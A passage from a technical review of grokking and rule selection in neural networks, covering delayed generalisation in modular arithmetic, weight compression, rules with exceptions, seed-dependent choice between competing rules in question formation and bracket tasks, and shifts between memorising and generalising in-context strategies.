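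Chou and colleagues propose that the representation improves slowly from early in training while the readout adapts much faster, so the readout fits features that help only with the training examples before the representation is good enough for new inputs. To support this, they measured how closely similarities between representations matched which inputs shared an answer. The match was much better for training inputs than for test inputs during the plateau, and this gap shrank as the networks generalised. The gap was far smaller in comparison networks that never showed a delay. Their account fits the gradual growth that Nanda and colleagues saw in the weights. However, the study measured the two speeds without varying one while holding the other fixed, so it is better evidence of what happens during the delay than of what causes it.

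The same measurements suggest that some reported cases of grokking are side effects of unusual training. In one experiment on handwritten digits, earlier researchers had multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou and colleagues found that the representation got worse before test accuracy rose, and that the network ended at about 80% accuracy, while a much simpler method reaches nearly 98%. With ordinary starting weights and more data, the delay in test accuracy disappeared. When test accuracy rises late, the network may therefore be recovering from damage to its representation earlier in training.

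Another explanation concerns the limits of computer arithmetic. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, list it as *softmax collapse* and credit it to Prieto and colleagues (2025). Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits. The softmax calculation adds up a term for every possible answer. If the correct answer has a term of 1 and its score leads the others by 17, each wrong answer has a term of about 0.00000004. Adding this to 1 and rounding gives exactly 1, so the calculated loss is zero and the slope that should raise the correct answer's score vanishes. A network that had memorised its examples very confidently could get stuck this way until something reduced its scores.

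Mehendale and Chopra designed their experiments for another purpose, but the results help to check this idea. They trained a small network on addition modulo 97 using squared error, which doesn't involve a softmax. By step 8,000, the network got about 98% of its training examples right but less than 5% of its test examples. Its test accuracy passed 95% at around step 12,600, and turning off weight decay left this time almost unchanged. So a delay can occur without a softmax or weight decay. The delay was fairly short, however. In their transformers, which used both, the gap between fitting the training data and generalising was thousands of steps longer in most runs, and either factor could have contributed.

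Chan and colleagues also greatly shortened the delay by swapping pairs of weights, which does not directly shrink them. Probably no single cause explains every case. The explanations are also partly compatible, because slow features and a fast readout could be why the generalising solution in the efficiency account takes longer to learn.

### Measuring the race between memorising and generalising

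If grokking requires a network to memorise faster than it learns the general rule, it should disappear in networks that memorise slowly. Song and Ye (2026) tested this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* by varying the size of small transformers that learned modular division. They trained each network on half of the division table and measured how many passes through the training data it took to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. To time memorisation separately, they trained networks of the same size on the same number of examples with random answers.

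A network large enough to memorise its training set does not necessarily grok. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight. Half of the division table modulo 113 has 6,328 entries, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits if nothing about it is predictable, so a network needs roughly 55,000 weights to store them all. Networks well above this estimated size still generalised with no delay, because learning the rule was quicker than memorising the answers.

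Larger networks memorise faster. According to the researchers' fit, random answers that take up half of a network's capacity need about 3,100 passes to learn, and answers that take up a tenth need about 37. The time to generalise also falls as networks grow, but less steeply, so at some size memorising becomes faster than generalising. Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the order of these crossing points almost perfectly matched the order of the sizes at which grokking began, but grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted.

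The fitted curves also imply that the crossing point disappears for large enough tables, because memorising takes too long whatever the size of the network. Song and Ye calculated that this should happen for primes above about 168, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 193. When they trained networks on larger tables, five combinations of prime and network size above 168 still grokked in all ten runs, but no combination did at 193, 197 or 199. The general trend held outside the range they fitted, which is more convincing than a close fit within it. One weakness is that a network learning division may also be memorising, so the measured time to generalise isn't the time the rule would take by itself.

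Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, looked at the timing across many more settings. The study planned 384 combinations of task, network width, share of the table used for training, learning rate and weight decay, nearly all with one random seed. Of these, 356 runs finished and 297 passed 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. A power law fitted to those 297 runs gave the following effects:

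| Change | Time to generalise |
|---|---|
| Double the share of the table used for training | Divided by 4.1 |
| Double the weight decay | Divided by 1.6 |
| Double the learning rate | Divided by 1.4 |
| Double the network's width | Divided by 1.2 |

The time was therefore roughly inversely proportional to the square of the amount of training data. The formula explained 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, or 82% after Kataria added interactions between the factors.

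This law is unreliable for smaller datasets. According to the formula, going from 30% of the table to 29% should lengthen training by about 7%, but Power and colleagues saw an increase of 40–50% for a cut of that size. Kataria used at least 30% of the table and a different kind of network. A steeper rise at the low end would be expected if the general rule's advantage disappears as the dataset approaches the critical size.

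Kataria also found that nearly all runs generalised when weight decay was at least 1.0, compared with fewer than 60% when it was 0.1, and conjectured that memorisation is stable when weight decay is below some minimum strength. This would contradict the claim that weight decay affects only how quickly networks generalise. But networks that hadn't generalised when the runs stopped at 150,000 steps might have done so with more training, and some networks grok with no weight decay at all, which makes a universal minimum unlikely.

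### Compression follows generalisation

A network's weights often become simpler around when it groks, so some researchers have suggested that the simplification causes grokking. A common measure of simplicity is the *effective rank* of a table of weights, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the table has a substantial effect. If *k* directions are equally strong and the rest have no effect, the effective rank is *k*. If there are two directions and one accounts for 90% of the total strength, the effective rank is about 1.4.

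Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, and 29 grokked. All 29 fitted their training examples within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. This wide spread made it possible to see whether the timing of compression, measured as a fall in the weights' effective rank, followed memorisation or generalisation. In one set of weights, the effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after the network reached 95%, whether it got there early or late. The fall began about 1,900 steps before that point, when test accuracy already averaged around 34%. Networks that memorised without grokking showed much less compression.

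Timing alone doesn't settle what causes what, so the researchers also forced some weights to have a low rank from the start. They did this by replacing a table of weights with the product of two narrower ones. Since this changes how gradient descent behaves even when the rank is not limited, they compared the results with networks that had the same two-part structure at full rank:

| Maximum rank | Grokked with the neurons' input weights capped | Grokked with the embedding capped |
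|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Capping the neurons' input weights at 32 left the average time almost unchanged, while caps of 24 and 16 lengthened it. Capping the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking, even though the finished solution needs only about 8 directions in the embedding. Oddly, a cap of 24 did far less harm than a cap of 32. Each cap had only five runs, so this difference could be chance, and the exact numbers may not be reliable.

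Imposing low rank early did not help, as it should have if low rank caused grokking. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking and not its cause. Their experiment rules out the simplest causal explanation, but a network might need many directions to find the rule and still benefit from losing them afterwards. They also found that the network's outputs came to depend on fewer directions just as it was removing the memorising components, which fits the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues describe.

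How long compression takes depends on what is measured. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) measured the effective rank of the embedding, which reached its lowest level about 20,000 steps after grokking. It contrasts this with work by Sivasankar, where a measure of the Fourier circuit reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. So a network can still be discarding what it no longer uses long after it has learned the general rule. If grokking is the rejection of one candidate for another, that rejection is drawn out, and the jump in accuracy does not mark its beginning or its end.

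### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

In modular addition, a network that has learned the rule no longer needs memorised answers. Most things worth learning still require some memorisation. For example, English verbs mostly form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went", so someone who knows only the rule will get it wrong.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this situation mathematically. Most training examples get their labels from a simple rule, and the remaining fraction *ε* get random labels, which represent isolated facts. The learner isn't told which examples are which. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and also reproduce the random labels it saw in training.

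A purely linear learner can't do both well, because any change that helps it fit the random labels also distorts its version of the rule. More flexible learners can. The paper analyses *kernel methods*, which predict the label of an input by comparing it with every training example. Let *ρ* measure the similarity of two inputs, so that it is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the purposes of the theory, a wide range of kernel methods behave as if they compared inputs with the function

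*K*(*ρ*) = *a*²*ρ* + *b*²*ρ*²

Two random inputs with 10,000 components typically have a similarity of about 0.01. The first term is then 0.01*a*², which is small for one example but adds up across thousands of examples that follow the same rule. The second term is only 0.0001*b*². When an input is compared with its own stored copy, both terms are at full size. The learner can therefore use the second term to correct the label of one example with hardly any effect on other inputs. The rule and the exceptions share the same weights, but the rule relies mostly on the first term and the exceptions mostly on the second.

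If *b* is too large relative to *a*, the learner recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. If *b* is too small, learning the rule as well as possible requires a weight penalty that makes the learner forget some facts. For learners trained with squared error, there is a ratio at which one solution recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as that method allows. With 10% facts, *a* and *b* should be nearly equal. In the paper's example with this share of facts and limited data, the best such learner gets about 21% of new inputs wrong, compared with 20% for an ideal Bayesian learner.

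The theory describes learners with fixed features after training has finished, so it doesn't explain how a network would reach such a solution. Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their own features. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, mixing in 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels, then froze the features and refitted the final layer with different weight penalties. With random features, the version most accurate on cats and dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels, whereas with features learned by a four-layer network, the most accurate version still reproduced all of them.

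In modular addition, the memorising solution weakens because it fits the same training examples as the rule, but less efficiently. Where there are real exceptions, no rule covers them, and the training loss keeps supporting whatever stores them. This limits how far one can generalise from grokking. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when a network with a little weight decay learned both modular addition and a set of random answers. In such cases, the solution that fits best is a rule with a list of exceptions, so it makes little sense to ask whether the network has learned the rule or memorised the data.

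### Does grokking produce a new way of reasoning?

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that combine two facts to challenge the common description of grokking as the moment a network understands its task. For example, a model that knows who Barack's wife is and when Michelle was born should be able to say when Barack's wife was born. The expected way to do this is to work out the intermediate answer, Michelle, somewhere in the model's middle layers.

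The researchers created 40,000 artificial facts and trained transformers that use the same weights in successive layers. The training data included every fact individually, but its two-step questions used only 95% of them. The test questions used the other 5%. A model learned its training set in about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 or so, it began to produce the right intermediate answers for the test questions, and its final answers became reliable at about a million steps.

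He, Zhang and colleagues then trained another model with extra two-step questions, in which each reserved fact appeared in both the first and the second position. This model reached the same stage within 300,000 steps. In both models, the intermediate answer appeared in the middle layers. The model had also been using this path for other facts early in training. They conclude that grokking gradually connects more memorised facts to an existing path rather than creating a new way of reasoning, and that with enough suitable examples a model can make these connections without the delay.

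The first part of this conclusion is plausible and agrees with the evidence from modular addition that the general solution forms before test accuracy jumps. The second part is a weaker challenge than it seems. The faster model was trained on examples that used every reserved fact in the way the test required, and the slower one was not. That is a good reason to collect better data where possible, but it doesn't show that grokking achieves nothing when such data are missing. The results also apply only to transformers that reuse their weights across layers. In ordinary transformers, later layers may not have access to facts stored in earlier ones.

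A further experiment raises a more serious problem for identifying grokking by its learning curve. When the extra questions included the reserved facts only in the second position, test accuracy still rose long after the model had learned its training set, but the correct intermediate answer did not appear in the middle layers. The model may have represented that answer in a form the researchers' method could not decode, but it also behaved differently from the models that did produce intermediate answers. After further training on 2,000 new facts, it memorised them but could not combine them with facts it had already learned. The other models could use a new fact straight away in the first step of a question, but they also failed when the second step needed one.

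## Experiments on many networks trained on the same ambiguous data

Ordinary test examples can show whether a network has learned modular addition, but not whether it has learned "copy bit 1" or "copy bit 2" when the two bits match in every example. To study such cases, researchers train many networks on data that fits both rules, then test them on inputs where the rules give different answers. Each network's answers indicate which rule it learned, so researchers can count how often networks learn each one.

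### Turning statements into questions

The best-known version of this design comes from linguistics. To turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb such as "do" or "does" to the front. "The newts do see my yak who does fly" becomes "Do the newts see my yak who does fly?" Two rules fit this example. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the *hierarchical rule* moves the auxiliary of the main clause. But for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the hierarchical rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions that separate the two rules but all learn the hierarchical one, so they must have an innate preference for it.

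*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018) used this task to look for a similar preference in neural networks. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen extended the work to more than 3,500 networks of an older kind that reads a sentence one word at a time. They usually trained 100 networks of each design and recorded how often each network began its question with the main clause's auxiliary. In one design, changing how the network looked back at the input cut the median from 78% to 17%, although this change has no obvious connection with grammar. In another, the score ranged from 17% to 90% across networks that differed only in their random seed. Only networks whose structure followed the correct grammatical tree of each sentence favoured the hierarchical rule on both this task and a second one.

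Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, later found that ordinary transformers, which have no built-in tree, often learn the hierarchical rule if training continues long after they have mastered the familiar kinds of sentence. They call this late learning *structural grokking*. In ordinary grokking a rule replaces memorised answers, but here one general rule replaces another that already fitted the training data perfectly. On tasks where earlier studies had reported accuracies below 20%, average accuracy reached 80%. Networks of medium depth succeeded most often, and very shallow or very deep ones rarely did.

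Variation between runs also occurs with natural sentences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test examples, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence implies the other, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The low scorers were apparently answering yes whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies using this shortcut and the copies using grammar lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language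 Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

Researchers often average their results over several random seeds. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this treats the differences between runs as noise. An average of 50% could come from a hundred networks that each follow the hierarchical rule half the time, or from fifty that always follow it and fifty that never do.

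### Counting or nesting brackets

For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject bracket strings like those described earlier, each up to 40 brackets long. The *counting rule* checks only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The *nesting rule* also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The table includes a cruder rule, which accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket:

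| String | Where it appears | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Training | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| ((() | Training | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| ))() | Training | Reject | Reject | Reject |
|)( | Test only | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| )(() | Test only | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The test set contained 1,000 strings like the last two. A network scored 100% if it rejected them all, as the nesting rule does, and 0% if it accepted them all. The first-symbol rule scores about 55%, because about 55% of the test strings start with a closing bracket.

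All 270 networks got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but they differed greatly on the new ones. Depth had a large effect:

| Layers | Networks | Scored exactly 0% (counting) | Followed the first symbol | Scored at least 90% (close to nesting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Li and colleagues plotted the networks by their outputs on the new strings and found clusters around the three rules. They conclude that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, with no continuum. That conclusion fits the one-layer networks well but is less convincing for the deeper ones, since about 130 of those 180 scored between 10% and 90%, and only three applied the nesting rule to every new string.

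Weight decay made networks with the same settings behave more alike, but it pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting and two-layer networks towards nesting. If weight decay favours simple rules, then which rule is simpler must depend on the architecture. Even with all the settings fixed, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could move a network's score by more than 90 percentage points.

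They found similar clusters in 79 transformers trained on question formation. The transformers had the same architecture and settings and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All answered familiar examples perfectly, but on new sentences some followed the linear rule and others followed the hierarchical one.

### Discarded rules that return

The first-symbol rule is wrong for about a quarter of the training strings, so no network could have relied on it alone. But 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay followed it on the new strings, and these 18 gave nearly identical answers on individual strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was useful early in training and that these networks later learned to suppress it, but only on the training strings.

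A simple scoring formula shows how a suppressed rule could determine the output again on new strings. The score is +1 if the string begins with an opening bracket and −1 if it begins with a closing one, minus the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string is accepted if the score is above zero. For example, ((() scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is correctly rejected. The formula classifies every training string correctly because all the strings have even length, so any nonzero difference is at least 2 and outweighs the first symbol. In the new strings the difference is always zero, so the score depends only on the first symbol.

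The training examples contradict the first-symbol rule but are consistent with this formula. Once the network has added a correction for the cases the old rule gets wrong, the examples no longer push it to remove the old rule, but weight decay can. This is consistent with the results, in which every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up with the counting rule.

The evidence that the rule is left over from early training is less direct. Many one-layer networks that finished with the counting rule had scored about 55% on the new strings at some point during training. But Li and colleagues could check individual judgements at only five checkpoints, and they inferred the leftover circuit from behaviour without isolating it in the weights. A network might instead have learned the count and the first symbol together.

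In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) looked for the less favoured rule inside transformers trained to form questions. The transformers had 48 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The researchers searched for sets of heads they could switch off to make a network follow a chosen rule, leaving all other weights unchanged. One network began 30% of the test questions with the main clause's auxiliary. Switching off one set of heads raised this to 100%, and switching off a different set lowered it to zero. In the second case, the network still handled familiar sentences perfectly.

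They repeated the search throughout training. A subnetwork that followed the linear rule appeared after about 6,000 steps, and one that followed the hierarchical rule appeared after about 9,000. At that point, the full network was still 5% accurate on the new sentences. It later moved towards the hierarchical rule, but the linear subnetwork remained for most of training.

The search used 100 of the unfamiliar sentences to choose the heads, so it might have created the rules it was looking for. It failed on networks with random weights, but this is a weak check because an untrained network has little for a search to work with. For a better check, Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule. They then found no linear subnetwork, even after trying 128 versions of the search. When they instead added examples that fitted only the linear rule, they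 found no hierarchical subnetwork. Puzzlingly, the method found neither rule in networks with one head per layer, although these networks generalised better on average than ones with four.

These results make it hard to describe training as rejecting hypotheses. Evidence against the linear rule kept it from forming, or at least kept the search from detecting it. Without such evidence, the rule lost most of its influence on the network's answers but stayed in the weights. The first-symbol rule apparently survived even though many training examples contradicted it.

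*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes something similar in language models trained on ordinary text. At one stage of training, the models do worse than chance on a task because they copy a repeated name when they shouldn't. They recover as another computation, which suppresses the copying, gets stronger. Transplanting the weights for this later computation into an early checkpoint moved the checkpoint's behaviour part of the way towards that of the finished model.

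### Predicting the rule from attention

If a network's rule shows up only on unfamiliar inputs, it would be useful to predict the rule without needing such inputs. Li and colleagues tried to do this using the attention heads of the bracket networks. Each head gives every position in the string a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. The researchers looked at these weights at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer.

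The nesting rule fails at any position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, such as the third bracket in `())(`. Some attention heads gave all such positions more weight than the other positions, or gave them all less. The researchers predicted that a network would use the nesting rule on new strings if one of its heads did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head leaned towards nesting, but only 68% of the networks that leaned towards nesting had one.

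A network's depth, width and weight decay predicted whether it was a nesting network even better than its heads did, as long as the predictor had seen other networks with the same settings. The score is how often a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 50%. The settings alone scored 95% and the heads 85%. For combinations of depth and weight decay that the predictor had never seen, the settings fell to 54% but the heads still scored 73%, which suggests that the heads contained some information about the individual network.

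In the question-formation networks, the corresponding heads focused on the main clause's auxiliary. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those leaned towards the hierarchical rule. That is only modestly better than predicting the hierarchical rule for all 79 networks, which would have been right about 67% of the time, judging by the reported figures.

The heads that predict a network's rule do not always carry it out. Li and colleagues tested this by overwriting the attention weights in the bracket networks so that every head attended equally to all the positions available to it. In networks whose heads consistently picked out the violations in the new strings, this ablation made nesting behaviour less common, as expected if the heads carry out the rule. Other networks had heads that picked out the violations only if the string ended on one, and otherwise picked out the remaining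 positions. These networks also tended to use the nesting rule, but the ablation made them follow it *more* often, so the heads' attention patterns had been interfering with the rule. In the question-formation networks, ablating the predictive heads changed the average score by less than one percentage point.

So a pattern can be a sign of a rule without implementing it, perhaps because it is a side effect of learning the rule. Whether such a prediction counts as an explanation is disputed. The ablations also affected familiar and unfamiliar strings very differently. In the bracket networks, they lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, even where they greatly changed the answers to unfamiliar ones. An ablation study that used only familiar data could easily have missed the effect on unfamiliar strings.

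### How other data change the choice

Some examples in the question-formation data are statements that the network must copy unchanged, such as "The newts who don't fly do see my yak". They don't show which auxiliary to move in a question, but Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that these statements strongly affect which rule a network learns.

The sentence about the newts is *centre-embedded*, meaning that a clause interrupts the main one. To predict "do" after "fly", a network has to connect it with "newts", several words earlier. Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied the statements. When they removed all the statements, or used only statements that weren't centre-embedded, none of the 50 networks in either group learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements were centre-embedded, most networks favoured it.

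Networks seem more likely to learn the hierarchical rule when it is also useful for another part of the task. Ahuja and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing five ways of training networks on several tasks of this kind. Only training them to predict every word, including those of the original statement, consistently produced the hierarchical rule. They also compared simple grammars and found that transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule when a hierarchical grammar offered the better balance of simplicity and fit to the whole dataset.

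Qin and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of statement in five proportions and trained 50 networks on each mixture. They measured instability as the average change in a network's score on the new sentences between consecutive checkpoints, 2,000 steps apart. The networks that stabilised ended with scores near 0% or 100%. With a mixture such as 90% centre-embedded statements and 10% of the simpler kind, some stable networks followed one rule and some the other, while many other networks kept swinging back and forth.

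Training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed stable throughout these swings. Although the swings might look like a learner going back and forth between two hypotheses, the network was not visibly rewarded for adopting either rule or penalised for dropping it.

Qin and colleagues found that the variety of the statements mattered as well. When the centre-embedded statements contained fewer than five different grammatical structures, training was stable, but the networks learned no general rule and applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With at least 50, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified transformer. A shortcut based on position fits all the training data, and the network avoids it only if the training sequences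 are diverse enough.

### When some examples contradict the shortcut

Real datasets usually contain a few examples that count against a shortcut. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, studied this situation using lists of five numbers. The correct rule is whether their sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, and tested the networks on lists where it was always wrong. With 30 seeds per setting, these are the shares of networks that got every test list right at some point in training:

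| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The one-layer results are what one would expect if networks weigh a shortcut by how well it fits the data. The two-layer results are the reverse, since these networks never found the correct rule when the shortcut was useless and usually found it when the shortcut worked 90% of the time.

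Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network answers the easy 90% confidently, those examples produce almost no slope, so the other 10% dominate training. A network with a second layer may then have the capacity to build the correct rule. When the shortcut is useless, this imbalance does not develop. The measured slopes fit this account, but the researchers did not test it by changing the slopes. The effect of depth was also reversed on one of their four tasks.

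With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer networks in the 90% setting learned the correct rule and reached perfect test accuracy, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly following the shortcut. They did so even though the training data still contained about 1,600 lists that contradicted the shortcut.

*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) suggests that such variation is greatest near the limit of what a network can learn. Repeated runs learned the rule at almost the same time on an easier task, but only one of three runs of the same model learned it on a harder task, even with 65,536 training examples. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

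### Larger models

Nearly all of these networks are tiny by current standards, and researchers built their training data to fit exactly two competing rules. A large language model trains on such varied text that many pairs of rules will give different predictions somewhere in it. Where ambiguities remain, researchers may not know which rules to compare, so they can't construct inputs that would separate them. Training hundreds of copies of a frontier model to find out how often it learns each rule would also be far too expensive.

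*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions became more alike and then diverged. They slowly converged again in the larger models, but never in the smaller ones. Larger models may therefore depend less on the random seed, but agreement on ordinary text is weak evidence of agreement on unusual inputs. The 100 copies of BERT also agreed closely on ordinary examples.

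*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks of many sizes to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. If each size were trained only once, an ability could seem to appear suddenly as models grow, only because the larger model's run happened to be in the better group.

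## Experiments on networks that infer a rule from their prompt

A network that learns in context can follow a different rule for each prompt without any change to its weights, whereas a network trained to form questions applies whatever rule its weights contain to every sentence. While reading a prompt, the in-context learner may compare possible rules with the examples it contains. Training is a separate process that produces the network's strategy for doing this, and further training can replace that strategy.

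### Two ways to predict the next ball

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, examines both processes in small transformers. In the simplest of its three settings, the researchers created a set of imaginary urns, each with its own random mix of coloured balls. For every training sequence, they picked one urn and drew balls from it, returning each ball before the next draw. The transformer had to predict the colour of each ball from the ones before it.

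They compared its predictions with those of two ideal Bayesian learners:

- The *memorising predictor* has a prior over the urns in the training set and gives no probability to any others. It works out how probable each of these urns is, given the balls so far, and averages their colour proportions accordingly.
- The *generalising predictor* has a prior over the true task distribution, meaning all the urns that the researchers could have created. Every mix of colours was equally likely, so the averaging reduces to a simple formula. With *m* colours, if *n*ₖ of the *n* balls so far had colour *k*, the next ball has colour *k* with probability (*n*ₖ + 1)/(*n* + *m*).

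Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the rest are blue. The prompt contains 12 red balls and 8 blue. A red draw is four times as probable from the mostly red urn, and a blue draw is four times as probable from the other, so the odds in favour of the mostly red urn are 4¹²/4⁸ = 256 to 1. The memorising predictor gives red a probability of (256 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/257, or 80%. The generalising predictor gives it (12 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 59%.

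| Balls so far | Memorising predictor: next is red | Generalising predictor: next is red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 4 red, 1 blue | 79% | 71% |
| 12 red, 8 blue | 80% | 59% |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 80% | 60% |

If the balls come from the mostly red urn, the memorising predictor gets close to the right answer sooner. If they come from a new urn with 60% red balls, it settles on 80% and further evidence does not correct it, because its list contains no better urn.

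In the regression setting, each task is a hidden list of numbers. The output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its number in the list, plus some noise. The memorising predictor averages the lists from training, giving more weight to those that better fit the examples in the prompt. The generalising predictor estimates a new list from those examples using ridge regression, a standard statistical method. In the classification setting, the prompt contains labelled items and ends with a noisy version of one of them. The memorising predictor uses the item's label from training, while the generalising predictor in effect copies the label of the most similar item in the prompt.

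In all three settings, the transformers' behaviour depended on the number of tasks in training, which ranged from 4 to 4,096. With few tasks, they soon behaved like the memorising predictor, while with very many they usually behaved like the generalising one until training stopped. With intermediate numbers, they generalised first and memorised later, a pattern researchers call *transient generalisation*.

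The network generalises before it memorises, which is the opposite order to grokking. Unlike in modular addition, memorising the training urns can bring the training loss below what the general formula allows, so training keeps pushing the network towards memorisation.

### Posterior odds from loss and complexity

To explain when the switch happens, Wurgaft and colleagues treat the transformer's output as a blend:

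output = *p* × memorising prediction + (1 − *p*) × generalising prediction

If *p* is 50%, the blended probability of red after the prompt with 12 red balls and 8 blue ones is about 69%. The balls in the prompt affect both predictions but not *p*, which depends only on training. According to this formula, even a long prompt from an obviously new urn would not shift the blend towards the generalising predictor.

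The researchers interpret *p* as the posterior probability of the memorising predictor after training. By Bayes' rule, the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are the sum of an evidence term and a prior term.

The evidence term comes from the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor assigns to the data. If the memorising predictor's average loss is lower by Δ*L*, each training sequence adds an average of Δ*L* to an ideal Bayesian learner's log odds in favour of that predictor. Transformers use their data less efficiently, so the researchers replace the number of training steps, *N*, with γ*N*^(1−α). They assume that a network's excess loss after *n* steps is proportional to 1/*n*^α, so the total over *N* steps is proportional to *N*^(1−α).

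The prior term favours short programs, as in Solomonoff induction. A predictor whose shortest program has *K* bits gets a prior weight of 2 to the power −*K*^β, where β adjusts how heavily a transformer penalises complexity. Nobody can compute *K* exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data with four standard compression programs and used the smallest result. The memorising predictor needs a table of every training urn, so its *K* grows with the number of urns. Together, the two terms give

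ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − (*K*ₘ^β − *K*₉^β) ln 2

where *K*ₘ belongs to the memorising predictor and *K*₉ to the generalising one. Only α, β and γ are fitted parameters.

As an invented example, suppose that the complexity term is 50, Δ*L* is 0.01, γ is 10 and α is ½. The evidence term is then 0.1√*N*, and *p* is 0.5% after 200,000 steps, 50% after 250,000 and 99% after 300,000. Doubling the complexity term to 100 would delay the switch from 250,000 steps to a million. Adding more urns also delays the switch, because a table with thousands of urns gives nearly the same predictions as the general formula, which makes Δ*L* smaller.

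To test the formula, the researchers trained 11 transformers on different numbers of tasks and saved many checkpoints of each. They fitted the three parameters to 80% of the combinations of number of tasks and training time, and predicted the rest. They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and task size. The formula used the transformers' outputs but not their weights. On average, it explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions for regression, matched 92% of their classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their predictions for urns. A measure of how close each transformer was to one predictor relative to the other had a correlation of at least 0.98 with *p*. An earlier method fitted the blend separately at every checkpoint, which would have taken over 900 parameters for many of the 72 combinations.

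The fit leaves out the beginning of training, when neither predictor describes the transformer well, and covers only sequences from tasks seen in training. In three of the classification conditions, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five, because the compressed files did not reflect how easily the transformer memorised a few items. Some transformers also stopped moving towards memorisation earlier than the formula predicted. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought them closer to the predicted path, but in one regression experiment this worked with 500 warm-up steps and largely failed with 5,000.

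### In-context learning that appears and then fades

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes a wider pattern, *transient in-context learning*, in which a model that can solve a task either from its prompt or from memorised answers first uses the prompt, then gradually switches to memory. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied this switch inside two-layer transformers in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* and found that the later strategy still depends on the prompt.

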